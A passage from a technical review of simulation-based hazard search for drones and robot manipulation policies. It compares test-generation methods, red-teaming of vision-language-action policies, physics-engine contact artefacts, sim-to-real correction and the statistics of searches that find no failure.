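|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 43 of 56 | 19.2 / 3.1 / 25.3 | 4.1 / 3.1 / 3.1 | 5.50 |
| Shrinah and colleagues | 58 of 60 | 11.9 / 9.1 / 10.9 | 2.7 / 1.4 / 2.4 | 6.50 |
| TLQD | 21 of 60 | 6.7 / 1.1 / 9.1 | 23.3 / 14.4 / 39.6 | 8.25 |
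| Surrealist (baseline) | 21 of 53 | 18.3 / 2.4 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 2.7 / 4.3 | 9.75 |

The baseline came last of these four methods overall, but on the first mission it was almost as good as the leader at finding severe failures. On the third mission it found none that held up. Such uneven results are expected from a local search that depends on its starting point.

### When the same test gives different results

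In the drone simulator, the same behaviour can produce different scores, whereas the robot-cell studies assume that its score is always the same. The scores differ partly because several program threads run at once and their timing varies. Khatiri and colleagues found the largest differences in the most dangerous layouts, where a tiny delay can change which side of an obstacle the drone passes.

Their search handles this by simulating each layout ten times and using the worst result. This is sensible for a safety test, because a layout that causes a crash in one run out of ten is still hazardous. But the search accepts any improvement over the best score, however small, so one flight that goes badly by chance can lead it to a layout that is no more dangerous than its neighbours. The crash rate of 25% may also be slightly too high, because it comes from the same ten simulations the search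 used to choose the layout.

The repeats take up most of the computing time. One evaluation took 388 seconds on average, with its ten simulations running in parallel. At that rate, a search that finds its best layout after 37 evaluations takes about four hours, and the full 50 evaluations take more than five. On a computer running one simulation at a time, the 500 runs in those 50 evaluations could take up to 54 hours. By comparison, 500 runs took about 30 minutes on Huck's workstations.

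The competition limits would not allow ten repeats of every layout. The next table shows what 200 runs can cover. It uses a layout that is unsafe in 84% of runs and causes a crash in 25%, like the average final layout in the 2023 study.

| Runs per layout | Layouts tested | Chance of seeing an unsafe flight | Chance of seeing a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 84% | 25% |
| 3 | 66 | more than 99% | 58% |
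| 5 | 40 | almost 100% | 76% |
| 10 | 20 | almost 100% | 94% |

A single run usually shows that such a layout is unsafe, although it would miss the crash three times out of four. It is therefore better to screen many layouts once, by distance, and repeat only the most promising. With 200 runs, a search could try 150 layouts once and then simulate the ten best another five times each.

The extra runs are necessary because some layouts that are unsafe in one simulation no longer count as unsafe after more runs. Shrinah and colleagues drew 60 layouts at random from those that had been unsafe in a first simulation and simulated each one three more times. Seven no longer counted as unsafe. When they instead chose the 60 highest-scoring layouts from a second search, only two no longer counted as unsafe. The 2024 winner, WOGAN-UAV, had 30 of 60 layouts confirmed, though factors other than chance,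 such as different computers, may explain some of the unconfirmed ones.

The result also depends on how one combines the repeated runs. Shrinah and colleagues average the closest distances. If the drone crashes in one run and passes at 2.3 m and 2.5 m in the other two, the average is 1.6 m, and the layout counts as safe. The same three runs would get 5, 0 and 0 severity points, an average of 1.7, so the average still reflects the crash. For a hazard search, it is better to average the points or report how many runs were unsafe.

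Some runs produce no usable result. Of the 900 simulations by Shrinah and colleagues, 73 reached the 500-second time limit before the drone finished its mission. These 73 runs took about ten hours in total.

### Scoring the variety of failures

A tool could earn a high severity score by finding one crash and reporting it 20 times with slightly different boxes. The robot-cell study has a similar problem, because one flaw may account for many of its 34 hazardous sequences. The competition organisers have tried three ways of rewarding variety.

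In 2024, they compared flight paths by dynamic time warping and reduced the total score by the share of tests whose path was almost the same as another's. If 15 of 20 tests were too similar, the tool kept a quarter of its score. Shrinah and colleagues set the limit for "too similar" at 75 to match the 2024 results. In the 2023 study, identical settings produced differences of up to 121, even after averaging five flights. The two studies used different flights, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but chance alone could make two copies of a test look different.

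The 2025 edition measured variety by how much the areas of two tests overlap, and variety counted for a quarter of the final ranking. This measure favours tools that report very few tests. On one mission, TGen-UQ received the best possible variety score, 1.00, with only five tests, one of them unsafe.

In 2026, variety counted for half of the ranking, split equally between obstacles and flight paths. The obstacle score is the total ground area the obstacles cover, divided by the average area of one obstacle. Forty equal boxes score 40 if none overlap and 1 if they are all in the same place. Small boxes do well because they overlap less. A further factor raises the score when obstacles differ in size. The flight score is the average distance from each test's flight to the most similar other flight.

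A method can do well on one score and badly on the other. The method by Shrinah and colleagues selects layouts by the obstacle score and came first on that score in all three missions, but its flight paths were among the least varied, probably because its small boxes caused only small detours. The flight score is more informative for finding different hazards because it depends on what the drone does, but it cannot show whether the same software fault caused two different flights.

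The variety score also counts harmless flights, so a tool can raise its score with flights that reveal no hazard. TLQD had by far the most varied flights, but only about a third of its scored tests were unsafe. The organisers could instead confirm each failure with repeated runs, then measure variety only among the confirmed failures.

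## Searching for failures of learned manipulation policies

A robot's policy is the program that turns what the robot senses into movements. In a learned policy, this program is a neural network whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. A designer could name the flaws in the robot cells, such as a gap in a scanner field or a stop that comes too late. But a learned policy may pick up one screwdriver nine times out of ten and usually drop another with a slightly different handle. An engineer would have no reason to expect this from the policy's design, so testing depends on simulation runs.

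The studies in this field have no simulated worker, and the search varies the objects, lighting, camera or obstacles instead. Most measure how often the robot completes its task rather than how often it endangers somebody.

### Bending objects until the robot drops them

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this by searching for object shapes that cause failures. The paper tests a network that proposes grasps for 22 household objects, two policies that plug in a USB connector, and a policy that opens a drawer. One USB policy receives only positions, and the other also receives a point cloud, which is a set of surface points measured by depth cameras.

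The search changes a shape in four steps:

1. The program represents the object as a mesh of small triangles and marks 25 points on its surface.
2. A person or the language model ChatGPT-4o chooses which points to move (the handles). The model sees the object from four sides and prefers changes that resemble real objects and are likely to trouble the robot. Other points, the anchors, stay fixed.
3. The program shifts the handles slightly, and a solver bends the rest of the surface smoothly to fit.
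4. The robot tries the new shape many times in simulation, from varied starting positions. Its success rate is the score, which the search tries to lower.

This is another two-level search. The upper level makes a discrete choice of which handles to use, and the lower level makes a continuous choice of how far to move them. The lower-level optimiser needs no gradients. It starts with ten versions of the object and moves a random half of the handles on each. After testing all ten, it discards the versions on which the robot performs best and replaces them with copies of those on which the robot performs worst. It repeats this for ten rounds. Moving only half of the handles at a time makes a new change less likely to undo an earlier useful one.

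Each search therefore tests 100 shapes. With 64 attempts per shape, this takes 6,400 simulated grasps for one object. The USB test uses 128 attempts per shape, or 12,800 in total, and the drawer test uses 4,096, or 409,600 in total. The robot-cell searches had at most 500 runs. Goel and colleagues can run far more simulations because their simulator runs many copies of the scene at once on a graphics card. A search takes between half an hour and four hours.

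### How far success fell

The next table shows how much the success rate fell relative to the original object. A relative drop of 76% would take a robot from 80% success to 19%. For the drawer, the table shows the drop in how far the robot pulls it open. In the last column, the search also had to keep the average movement of the handles below a limit.

| Task | Language model chose the handles | Person chose the handles | Small changes only |
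|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 76% | 63% | 58% |
| Opening a drawer | 62% | 99% | 45% |
| USB plug, positions only | 67% | 74% | 61% |
| USB plug, with point cloud | 78% | 72% | 43% |

Part of the drop is due to chance, because the table uses the worst result among 100 shapes. Suppose bending the object had no effect and the robot had a 50% chance of success on every attempt. With 64 attempts per shape, the worst of the 100 would still have a success rate of about 34%, which would look like a relative drop of 31%.

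Comparing the optimiser with random changes is therefore more informative. On the grasping task, with handles chosen by the language model, random changes produced a drop of 65% and the optimiser produced a drop of 76%. If both versions tested the same number of shapes, as the set-up suggests, most of the drop came from bending the objects at all, and the optimiser added about 11 percentage points. When the handles were also chosen at random, the drop was still 63%, as much as the optimiser achieved with handles chosen by a person.

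Goel and colleagues then printed four of the altered objects in plastic and tested them on real robot arms, with 40 attempts per USB plug and 20 per grasped object.

| Object | Success with original shape | Success with altered shape |
|---|---|---|
| USB plug, first altered shape | 90% | 22.5% |
| USB plug, second altered shape | 90% | 55% |
| Mustard bottle | 80% | 30% |
| Screwdriver | 90% | 35% |

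In simulation, the two altered plugs had success rates of 25% and 45%, so the real results were fairly close. These drops are too large to be due to chance. Four shapes are a small sample, though, and the researchers chose all of them because they had caused failures in simulation.

The altered plugs were also useful for training. Further training on the first one raised the policy's success with it from 25% to 88% in simulation and from 22.5% to 90% on the real arm. Goel and colleagues write that performance on the original plug was preserved, but this version's success with that plug fell from 96% to 87.5% in simulation.

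### Mapping where success turns into failure

In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) tries to map the conditions under which a robot starts to fail, rather than search for the worst shape. Kim, the sole author, works for AgentAI, the South Korean company that makes the ROBOGATE testing tool. The tool is open source, but AgentAI also ran the tests that support it. The robot in the mapping experiment follows a scripted pick-and-place program rather than a learned policy.

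Eight conditions vary, including the object's friction, mass and size, the number of obstacles and the error in the robot's joint positions. The first stage has 20,000 runs, half on a Franka arm with a two-finger gripper and half on a UR5e arm with a suction gripper. The second stage adds 10,000 runs on the Franka arm.

The first stage uses **Latin hypercube sampling**. For a plan with five runs, it divides the range of each condition into five equal slices and uses every slice exactly once. Friction slices 1 to 5 might be paired with mass slices 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. Five purely random runs would leave about a third of the slices for each condition empty. The method covers the full range of each condition, but not every combination of conditions. With five conditions and ten slices each, there are 100,000 combinations, and 10,000 runs can reach at most a tenth of them.

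The second stage concentrates on the area between reliable success and reliable failure. For each of the five continuous conditions, the program divides the range into ten equal bins and computes each bin's success rate. It then keeps the range from the lowest to the highest bin with a success rate from 30% to 70%. The new runs vary all five conditions within these narrower ranges, and 30% of the runs use heavy, slippery objects, where success changed fastest.

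This rule considers one condition at a time, which limits how well it can find the boundary. The Franka arm succeeded in 33.3% of its first-stage runs, so if a condition had no effect, every bin would have a success rate of about 33% and the rule would keep that condition's whole range. A bin with 50% success may also contain no uncertain cases, if the arm always succeeds with light objects there and always fails with heavy ones.

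The selection seems to have been imprecise. In the second stage, 31.1% of runs fell in the 30–70% zone, below the roughly 40% that Kim gives as the expected share for uniform sampling within the narrower ranges. The paper nevertheless calls this a moderate improvement.

### Testing the claim of better predictions

Kim fits a statistical model that predicts the risk of failure from the conditions, and measures its quality by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failed run than to a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.754 with the first-stage Franka runs and 0.780 with both stages.

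The second figure comes from 20,000 runs instead of 10,000, so a fair test would give both sampling methods the same number of runs. Kim presents such a comparison, with an AUC of 0.754 for 20,000 evenly spread runs and 0.780 for the two stages. But 0.754 is also the AUC reported for the first stage alone, which had 10,000 Franka runs. Either doubling the number of runs left the AUC unchanged to three decimal places, or the comparison reuses the earlier figure. The result for a third method, which samples only near the boundary, is an estimate.

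The AUC more likely rose because the set of runs to be ranked changed than because the model had more data. The robot succeeded in 33% of the first-stage runs and 64% of the second-stage runs, and a mixture of mostly hard and mostly easy cases may be easier to rank. More data alone would probably not have raised the AUC much, because 10,000 runs are plenty to fit the model's nine coefficients. Kim does not describe a separate set of test runs. Fitting one model to 20,000 evenly spread runs and another to 20,000 two-stage runs, then scoring both on the same new runs, would settle the question.

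### Failure boundary or worst case

The boundary is the set of conditions where the robot succeeds half the time. For an object of mass m in kilograms, Kim's fitted formula gives the friction at the boundary as

(1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m).

A 0.1 kg object needs a friction coefficient of 0.43 to reach 50% success, and a 1 kg object needs 0.82. (The paper gives 0.62 for 1 kg, which does not match its formula.) Above about 1.4 kg, the required coefficient is higher than any Kim tested.

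An operator can use a map like this to decide which objects to keep away from the robot. Goel and colleagues' worst-case search does not support that decision, because it returns individual shapes that cause failure without showing how common they are or how much change the robot can tolerate. But falsification needs only one such shape, and finding it takes fewer runs than mapping eight conditions. Averages can also hide a narrow dangerous area, such as a collision that occurs only with one size of object in one position.

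The boundary is also a poor operating limit. Kim recommends using the Franka arm only with a friction coefficient above 0.49, but overall success is just 50% at that value, and ROBOGATE requires 92% before a robot may go into use. By the same fitted model, a 92% success rate with a 0.1 kg object would require a friction coefficient of about 1.1.

The 30–70% rule selects the wrong conditions for finding hazards. If a robot completes its task in 99% of runs and hits something in the other 1%, an engineer following the rule would count those conditions as a clear success and do no further runs there. To map a safety boundary, the engineer would have to sample conditions where accidents are rare, which takes many more runs per condition.

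### Policies that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action policy (VLA) receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the bowl next to the plate", and outputs robot movements. Developers start with a model pretrained on images and text from the internet, then train it on recorded robot demonstrations. The policies often do very well on familiar scenes but fail when the camera or an object moves slightly.

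*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three searches, each limited to 3,200 runs, enough for 800 scenes at four runs per scene. The searches varied 25 scene parameters, including object positions, camera angle, lighting and table colour. The first search sampled at random near the normal scene, the second used CMA-ES to maximise failures, and the third, Q-DEG, used CMA-ES but also rewarded variety.

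Q-DEG measures how varied the scenes are by the activity they produce in the policy's network. It takes the activity of the last layers at the start of a run, reduces it to two numbers and uses them to place the scene in a grid of 100 × 100 cells. Each cell has a threshold that starts at zero and rises as the search finds failures there. A scene's reward is its failure rate minus its cell's threshold. If scenes in the same cell each have a 75% failure rate, the first gets a reward of 0.75, but the eleventh gets only 0.26. A scene with a 50% failure rate in an empty cell would get 0.50, so the reward steers the search towards new cells. Huck and colleagues had suggested a similar reward for new kinds of collision with their mobile robot.

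All three searches found hundreds of scenes where the policies sometimes failed, and Q-DEG's scenes were the most varied. The researchers then retested the original policies on a sample of these scenes. The table shows the success rates.

| Policy | Normal scenes | Found by random sampling | Found by CMA-ES | Found by Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 97% | 29% | 28% | 55% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 56% | 46% | 47% |
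| π0.5 | 98% | 77% | 55% | 38% |

Random sampling was enough to find hard scenes for π0-FAST, but guidance helped substantially for π0.5, the most robust of the three policies. Similarly, in Huck's tests with the light curtain, guided search performed better relative to random sampling as hazards became rarer.

The count of scenes should be read with caution. A scene counts if the policy fails in one, two or three of its four runs. A policy that succeeds 97% of the time will fail at least once in four runs about 12% of the time, so even 800 copies of the normal scene would add about 90 to the count. Scenes where all four runs fail don't count, because Zhao and colleagues want successful runs for further training. Sampling evenly across the whole permitted range therefore scored zero for π0-FAST, although the policy kept failing. A hazard search should keep the scenes where every run fails.

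Other studies choose scenes differently. *FATE-VLA* (2026) trains decision trees on earlier runs to help choose the next test. *VLAMotor* (2026) gives priority to scenes far from the training data and reports more failures than random generation with the same number of tests. In one group of tasks, however, it recorded 299 failures in 300 tests, and almost any search will find failures in a policy that fails that often.

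In an extreme case, Kim tested seven vision-language-action (VLA) policies, two of them versions of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, on 68 pick-and-place scenes in the simulator Isaac Sim. None of the policies completed a single scene, while a scripted controller completed all 68. One version of GR00T had just scored 97.65% on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated household tasks that runs in a different simulator, MuJoCo.

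Kim attributes the gap to differences between the simulators, and concludes that a good benchmark score does not show that a policy is ready for use. The conclusion is reasonable, but the test does not isolate the simulator as the cause, because the objects, tables and camera positions also differed. GR00T normally receives two camera views, but Kim describes only one screen-capture camera for these tests. The scripted controller's success rules out a broken arm or impossible scenes, but that controller probably does not use the images, so the connection between the camera and the policies could still be faulty. Rebuilding the LIBERO scenes in Isaac Sim, with the same cameras, would be a better test.

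### When a failed task is also a hazard

A robot that drops a sponge on a table has failed its task without endangering anyone, but one that drops a heavy part beside a worker's foot could cause an injury. A robot can also complete its task dangerously, for example by delivering the part correctly but swinging its arm past somebody's head on the way. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, lists task success and safety as separate properties. It describes LIBERO's success test as a true-or-false check of the final state. Such a check cannot detect a collision earlier in the run.

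Kim's results show that success rate is a poor guide to collision rate. All seven VLAs had a success rate of 0%, but the number of runs that ended in a collision ranged from 0 to 66 out of 68. In the mapping experiment, higher friction made the scripted robot more successful, but above a friction of about 0.77, collisions became the most common type of failure. A firmer grip let the robot carry more objects through the scene, where it could hit obstacles.

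*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches directly for unsafe behaviour by adding one risky object, such as a knife or a cup, to a scene that a VLA normally handles well. Like the drone search, the method starts from a successful run. It records the gripper's path and puts the object where the robot is likely to touch it. If nothing unsafe happens, it moves the object about a centimetre towards the nearest point of the gripper's new path, or towards the place where the gripper closed, and tries again, up to ten times.

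Six VLAs behaved unsafely in a reported 65% to 96% of cases. When the adjusted scenes were replayed on the same policy, only 46% to 71% of single runs were unsafe. The higher figures probably count a scene as unsafe if any attempt at it produced unsafe behaviour. Much of the effect comes from the initial placement, since 39% to 57% of single runs were already unsafe before any adjustment. A real arm picked up the knife or knocked over cups in more than 80% of trials.

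The most capable policies were often the most dangerous. OpenVLA completed 76.5% of its normal tasks and behaved unsafely in 65% of the risky scenes, while its improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97% and was unsafe in 90.5%. A policy that rarely reaches the object has fewer chances to touch a knife beside it. π0.5 had an unsafe rate of 95.5% and a success rate of 62%. If both figures describe the same runs, more than half of those runs were both successful and unsafe, and a search for task failures would have missed them.

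| Study | What the search or test counts | Contact, collision or force |
|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Object slips, plug does not go in, drawer stays closed | The simulator models contact, but the score ignores collisions and force |
| Kim | Task failures, sorted by type | Counts any contact between the arm and objects other than the target, without force |
| Zhao and colleagues | Task failures | Not measured |
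| RedVLA | Specified unsafe events, even if the task succeeds | Records whether an event such as a collision occurred |

None of these studies puts a person in the scene or compares a contact force with a limit for the human body. RedVLA comes closest, but its categories are damage to objects, the robot or the surroundings, and misuse of dangerous items.

An engineer could use these search methods to look for hazards by changing the score. The program could still bend the object or move the camera, but with a simulated worker standing nearby, and rate each run by the risk score used in the robot-cell searches. The search would then favour an altered object that makes the arm swing towards the worker over one that the gripper only drops. It would need more runs than the robot-cell searches because a learned policy can react differently each time.

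## Whether a simulated hazard is real, and what an empty search shows

All the searches so far use a simulator to decide whether a run is unsafe. In the robot cells, the simulator exposed the formal model's false alarms, but a simulator can produce its own. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, audited simulated runs of learned manipulation policies on five benchmarks and found many failures that came from the physics calculation.

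In one run, LingBot-VA, a policy that predicts future camera images along with its actions, puts a can in a basket and lets go. In one simulation step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although no part of the robot is touching it. The can flies out, and the benchmark records a failed task.

### How a physics engine throws an object

A simulator's physics engine computes movement and contact in small time steps, which last 4 ms in RoboTwin, the benchmark with the can. Objects can end a step partly inside each other, and the engine then has to push them apart. MuJoCo spreads this correction over several steps, but PhysX, the engine in RoboTwin, makes it in one step unless the user limits the correction speed. To remove a 20 mm overlap in 4 ms, PhysX has to move the object at 5 m/s, and the object then flies off at about that speed.

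In the can task, most of these overlaps did not exist. PhysX typically reported an overlap of about 21 mm, but in the runs that Zhou and colleagues traced, the two pieces were typically 15 mm apart when the step began, and the can moved less than 1 mm during it. RoboTwin's version of PhysX treats triangles below a fixed size as having no area when it computes distances. Small pieces of a thin basket wall can produce such triangles, and the calculation then stops early and the engine reports a deep overlap.

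Later versions of PhysX use a much smaller limit. With only this limit changed, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs on five container tasks, compared with 89 before. The engine threw an object in 12 runs before the change and in none after it.

### Detecting the errors and replaying the runs

Zhou and colleagues call these events contact artefacts. Their tool, SimuGuard, records every step and looks for artefacts in three stages:

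1. It looks for an object that has just touched something, moves faster than 0.5 m/s and has changed its velocity by at least 0.35 m/s in one step. The object must also travel at least 4 cm soon afterwards.
2. It discards movements that gravity explains. An object that falls 5 cm reaches about 1 m/s, so the tool keeps the event only if the object moved faster than 1.5 m/s.
3. It discards movements that the robot passes on through another object, such as bread in a basket that the robot is pushing.

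Five robotics engineers, who did not know where the video clips came from, judged 37 of 40 detected events in the can task to be physically implausible. On two other benchmarks, only 26% and 30% of the checked events were real artefacts, so a person still has to review the detected events.

To test whether an artefact determined the outcome, the tool rebuilds the scene and replays the recorded motor commands from the first step, which reproduces the run exactly. It then repeats the run but limits the thrown object's correction speed to 1 m/s from 0.1 seconds before the first artefact until 0.2 seconds after it. The next table shows the results for LingBot-VA and a second policy, HyVLA, on the five container tasks.

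| Policy | Failures with an artefact | Of these, now successes | Successes with an artefact | Of these, now failures | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 40 | 21 | 19 | 10 | 83.1% → 87.3% |
| HyVLA | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 90.0% → 91.0% |

More than half of these 69 outcomes changed, but the overall rates moved much less because the changes went in both directions. Some successes depended on an artefact, since a can that is thrown may land back in the basket. The researchers also applied the limit to 133 runs without artefacts, and none of those outcomes changed.

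### An optimiser may seek out simulator errors

A rare simulation artefact hardly affects an average success rate, but it can change the result of a hazard search, which looks for the highest risk score. A ten-second run has 2,500 steps of 4 ms, and one faulty step can set the score for the whole run. If one random run in 1,000 contained an artefact, 500 random runs would have a 39% chance of including at least one. An optimiser that maximises contact force could raise that chance, because it would move towards any parameters that produced an impossibly hard contact.

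This is an inference from how such optimisers work. Zhou and colleagues did not run a hazard search, and their audit does not cover CoppeliaSim, the simulator used for the two-phase search. The risk also depends on how the score calculates force. Huck's two-body model uses the relative speed at contact, so it avoids the extreme forces that an engine may apply to push objects apart, but a false contact could still turn a near miss into a collision.

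Other kinds of search have exploited simulator errors. In one case from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), simulated creatures evolved bodies with only a few cells, which made the simulator use longer time steps. A corrective force then gave them "free" energy, and they vibrated across the ground. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes agents that learned to play hide-and-seek and used a physics error to surf on boxes past their opponents' walls.

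In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) searched for such errors on purpose. They told an AI agent to break 25 robot simulations using only commands the robot could legally receive, and it found real defects in about three quarters of them. In a football simulation, pushing the ball into the turf launched it at high speed without any contact from the robot. These simulations were new and written by AI agents, so established simulators probably have fewer defects. None of these searches maximised the force on a person, but they make it plausible that a hazard search would also find simulation errors.

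### Correcting an average with real trials

A simulator can also be wrong in less obvious ways, for instance about friction or lighting. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed SureSim, a method that combines a few real trials with many simulated ones. The engineer tests a random selection of scenes both in simulation and on the real robot. These pairs show how far off the simulator is on average, and the method corrects for the difference:

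estimate = average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) in the paired scenes.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 400 of 500 simulated scenes, or 80%. In 20 other scenes, it succeeds 15 times in simulation (75%) and 12 times in reality (60%). The simulated success rate in those 20 scenes is 15 percentage points too high, so the estimated real success rate is 80 − 15 = 65%. The real trials alone would have given 60%, but the simulated results suggest that those 20 scenes were slightly harder than average.

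Badithela and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with two policies that pick up objects and put them down. With 60 paired trials and several hundred additional simulations, SureSim gave a narrower confidence interval than the 60 real trials alone. The researchers estimate that using simulation reduced the number of hardware trials needed for an interval that narrow by 20–25%.

The number of real trials that simulation saves depends on how well simulated and real results agree from scene to scene. The correlation was 0.72 for one policy and 0.59 for the other. When the researchers left out the hardest starting position for the second policy, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer helped. If real and simulated results have the same variance, the variance of their difference is 2 × (1 − correlation) times that variance. The difference therefore varies less than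 the real results only if the correlation is above 0.5, which is roughly where simulation starts to save trials.

An accurate average does not show that an individual hazard is real. Suppose a search finds a collision that happens in one scene out of 500. Sixty random real trials have only an 11% chance of including such a scene. If the collision is an artefact, removing it changes the average by 0.2 percentage points, so SureSim could estimate the average well without showing whether the collision is real. The engineer also can't use the hazardous scenes as the paired trials, because the method requires randomly chosen scenes. Badithela and colleagues describe predicting the real outcome from one specific starting condition as extremely challenging.

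### Checking a single hazard

The engineer therefore has to check the collision itself, preferably starting with the tests that take the least effort. An exact replay lets the engineer examine the contact step by step. An arm moving at 1 m/s covers 4 mm in a 4 ms step, so an overlap of 20 mm that appears within one step cannot come from the arm's movement. Replay alone does not confirm a hazard, because a deterministic simulator also repeats its errors. PhysX also cannot restore a saved state exactly once objects are touching, so Zhou and colleagues always replay from the start.

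The engineer can then repeat the run with a limit on the correction speed. If the collision disappears, it was probably an artefact. The limit may also soften a real impact, so this test is more useful for checking whether the arm touches the person than for measuring how hard it hits them. The limit should apply only around the suspicious contact. When Zhou and colleagues kept it on for entire runs, LingBot-VA's success rate on one basket task fell from 90% to 50%.

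Another quick test is to change the behaviour parameters slightly. If a gap in a scanner field causes the collision, it should still happen when the worker walks 1% faster or puts the part down a centimetre further away. An artefact may depend on the exact state of the calculation. In six of nine runs, Zhou and colleagues removed the artefact by writing the can's position back unchanged, which cleared stored contact data. But some real hazards also occur only within a narrow range of speeds, and the drone flights varied even between identical simulations. The engineer therefore needs to do more checks before dismissing a collision that disappears after a small change.

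A second physics engine can help identify errors in the first. Zhou and colleagues placed the can in 300 positions inside the basket, nearly all of them overlapping its walls. PhysX threw the can out in 91% of cases and MuJoCo in 5%. A collision that occurs in both engines is less likely to be an engine error, but both may use the same wrong stopping time for the robot. Disagreement between the engines may also come from a difference in set-up, as in the ROBOGATE test of policies in a new simulator.

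For a policy that uses cameras, the engineer should also check the images it received. In *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a fault that scrambled the camera images without an error message. They showed this by rerunning the same configuration with the fault fixed.

The most direct check on a simulated hazard is a physical test. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) searched for small patches of image noise that make a camera-guided rover leave its track. They selected 60 noise patterns, half of which had caused failures in simulation, and tested each once on the real rover. They compared each real run with two simulated runs of the same pattern, so the table contains 120 comparisons.

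| Result in simulation | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Stayed on the track | 28 | 31 |

When the simulated rover left the track, the real one did too in 95% of comparisons. But when the simulated rover stayed on the track, the real one still left it in 47% of cases. The real track had tighter turns, which may explain some of these missed failures. The test covered only one rover and one task, so the percentages may be very different for a robot cell.

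To test a collision with a worker, the engineer could replace the person with a force sensor on a spring and run the robot slowly. In the two-body model, force is proportional to speed, so 40 newtons at 0.25 m/s would correspond to 160 newtons at 1 m/s. If the sensor also moves at a reduced speed, the test can show whether the arm reaches the person's position and whether the scanner fails to detect the person.

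A slow test is less suitable for a hazard that depends on stopping distance. With constant braking, the distance grows with the square of the speed. An arm that needs 16 cm to stop from 1 m/s needs only 1 cm from 0.25 m/s, so it may stop in time in the slow test but not at full speed. The engineer would have to measure the stopping distance at full speed with nobody in the cell.

### When the search finds nothing

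If a search consists of independent random runs and none of them fails, the engineer can calculate an upper limit for the failure rate. Let p be the probability that a random run fails. The probability that 300 independent runs all end safely is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

After 300 safe runs in a row, the failure rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. For other numbers of runs, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

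| Independent runs without a failure | Upper limit for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An upper limit of 1% on the failure rate is weak evidence of safety. If a worker repeats a task 200 times a day, a 1% failure rate would mean two failures a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million runs, or 125 days on Huck's workstations at 3.6 seconds per run.

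The limit also applies only to the distribution the program draws its runs from. If it draws evenly from the 266 feasible sequences in the published robot cell, each sequence accounts for 0.4% of the draws. A hazard in just one sequence is therefore compatible with the 1% limit, and 300 draws would miss that sequence about a third of the time. Workers might still carry it out every week if it is a common mistake, such as forgetting to wait for the cart.

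If the engineer runs all 266 sequences once with the expected parameters and every run is safe, then no sequence is unsafe in the simulated cell with those parameters. This conclusion needs no statistics, but it doesn't extend to other parameter values.

Runs chosen by an optimiser give no such limit, because each choice depends on earlier scores and all 300 runs may fall in the same harmless area. In the tests on control models, Nelder–Mead used on its own never found a violation of one requirement, while random search found one every time. Anyone who applied the formula to the Nelder–Mead runs could have concluded that violations were rare.

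A guided search can therefore show that a system is unsafe, but not that it is safe. Testing the search on deliberately seeded flaws still gives some idea of how far to trust an empty result. Tree search, for example, rarely missed the hazard in the six robot cells. But that evidence applies only to flaws similar to the seeded ones.

An engineer who wants a statistical limit on the failure rate can reserve part of the simulation budget for independent random runs. If 200 of 500 runs were reserved and none of them failed, the limit would be about 1.5%. These runs can be done first, so that they also provide starting points for the optimiser. If the engineer then changes the cell to fix a flaw, they need new random runs to set a new limit.

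Even then, the limit applies only to the simulated cell. It does not cover hazards that the simulator fails to reproduce, such as those in the 28 comparisons where only the real rover left its track.
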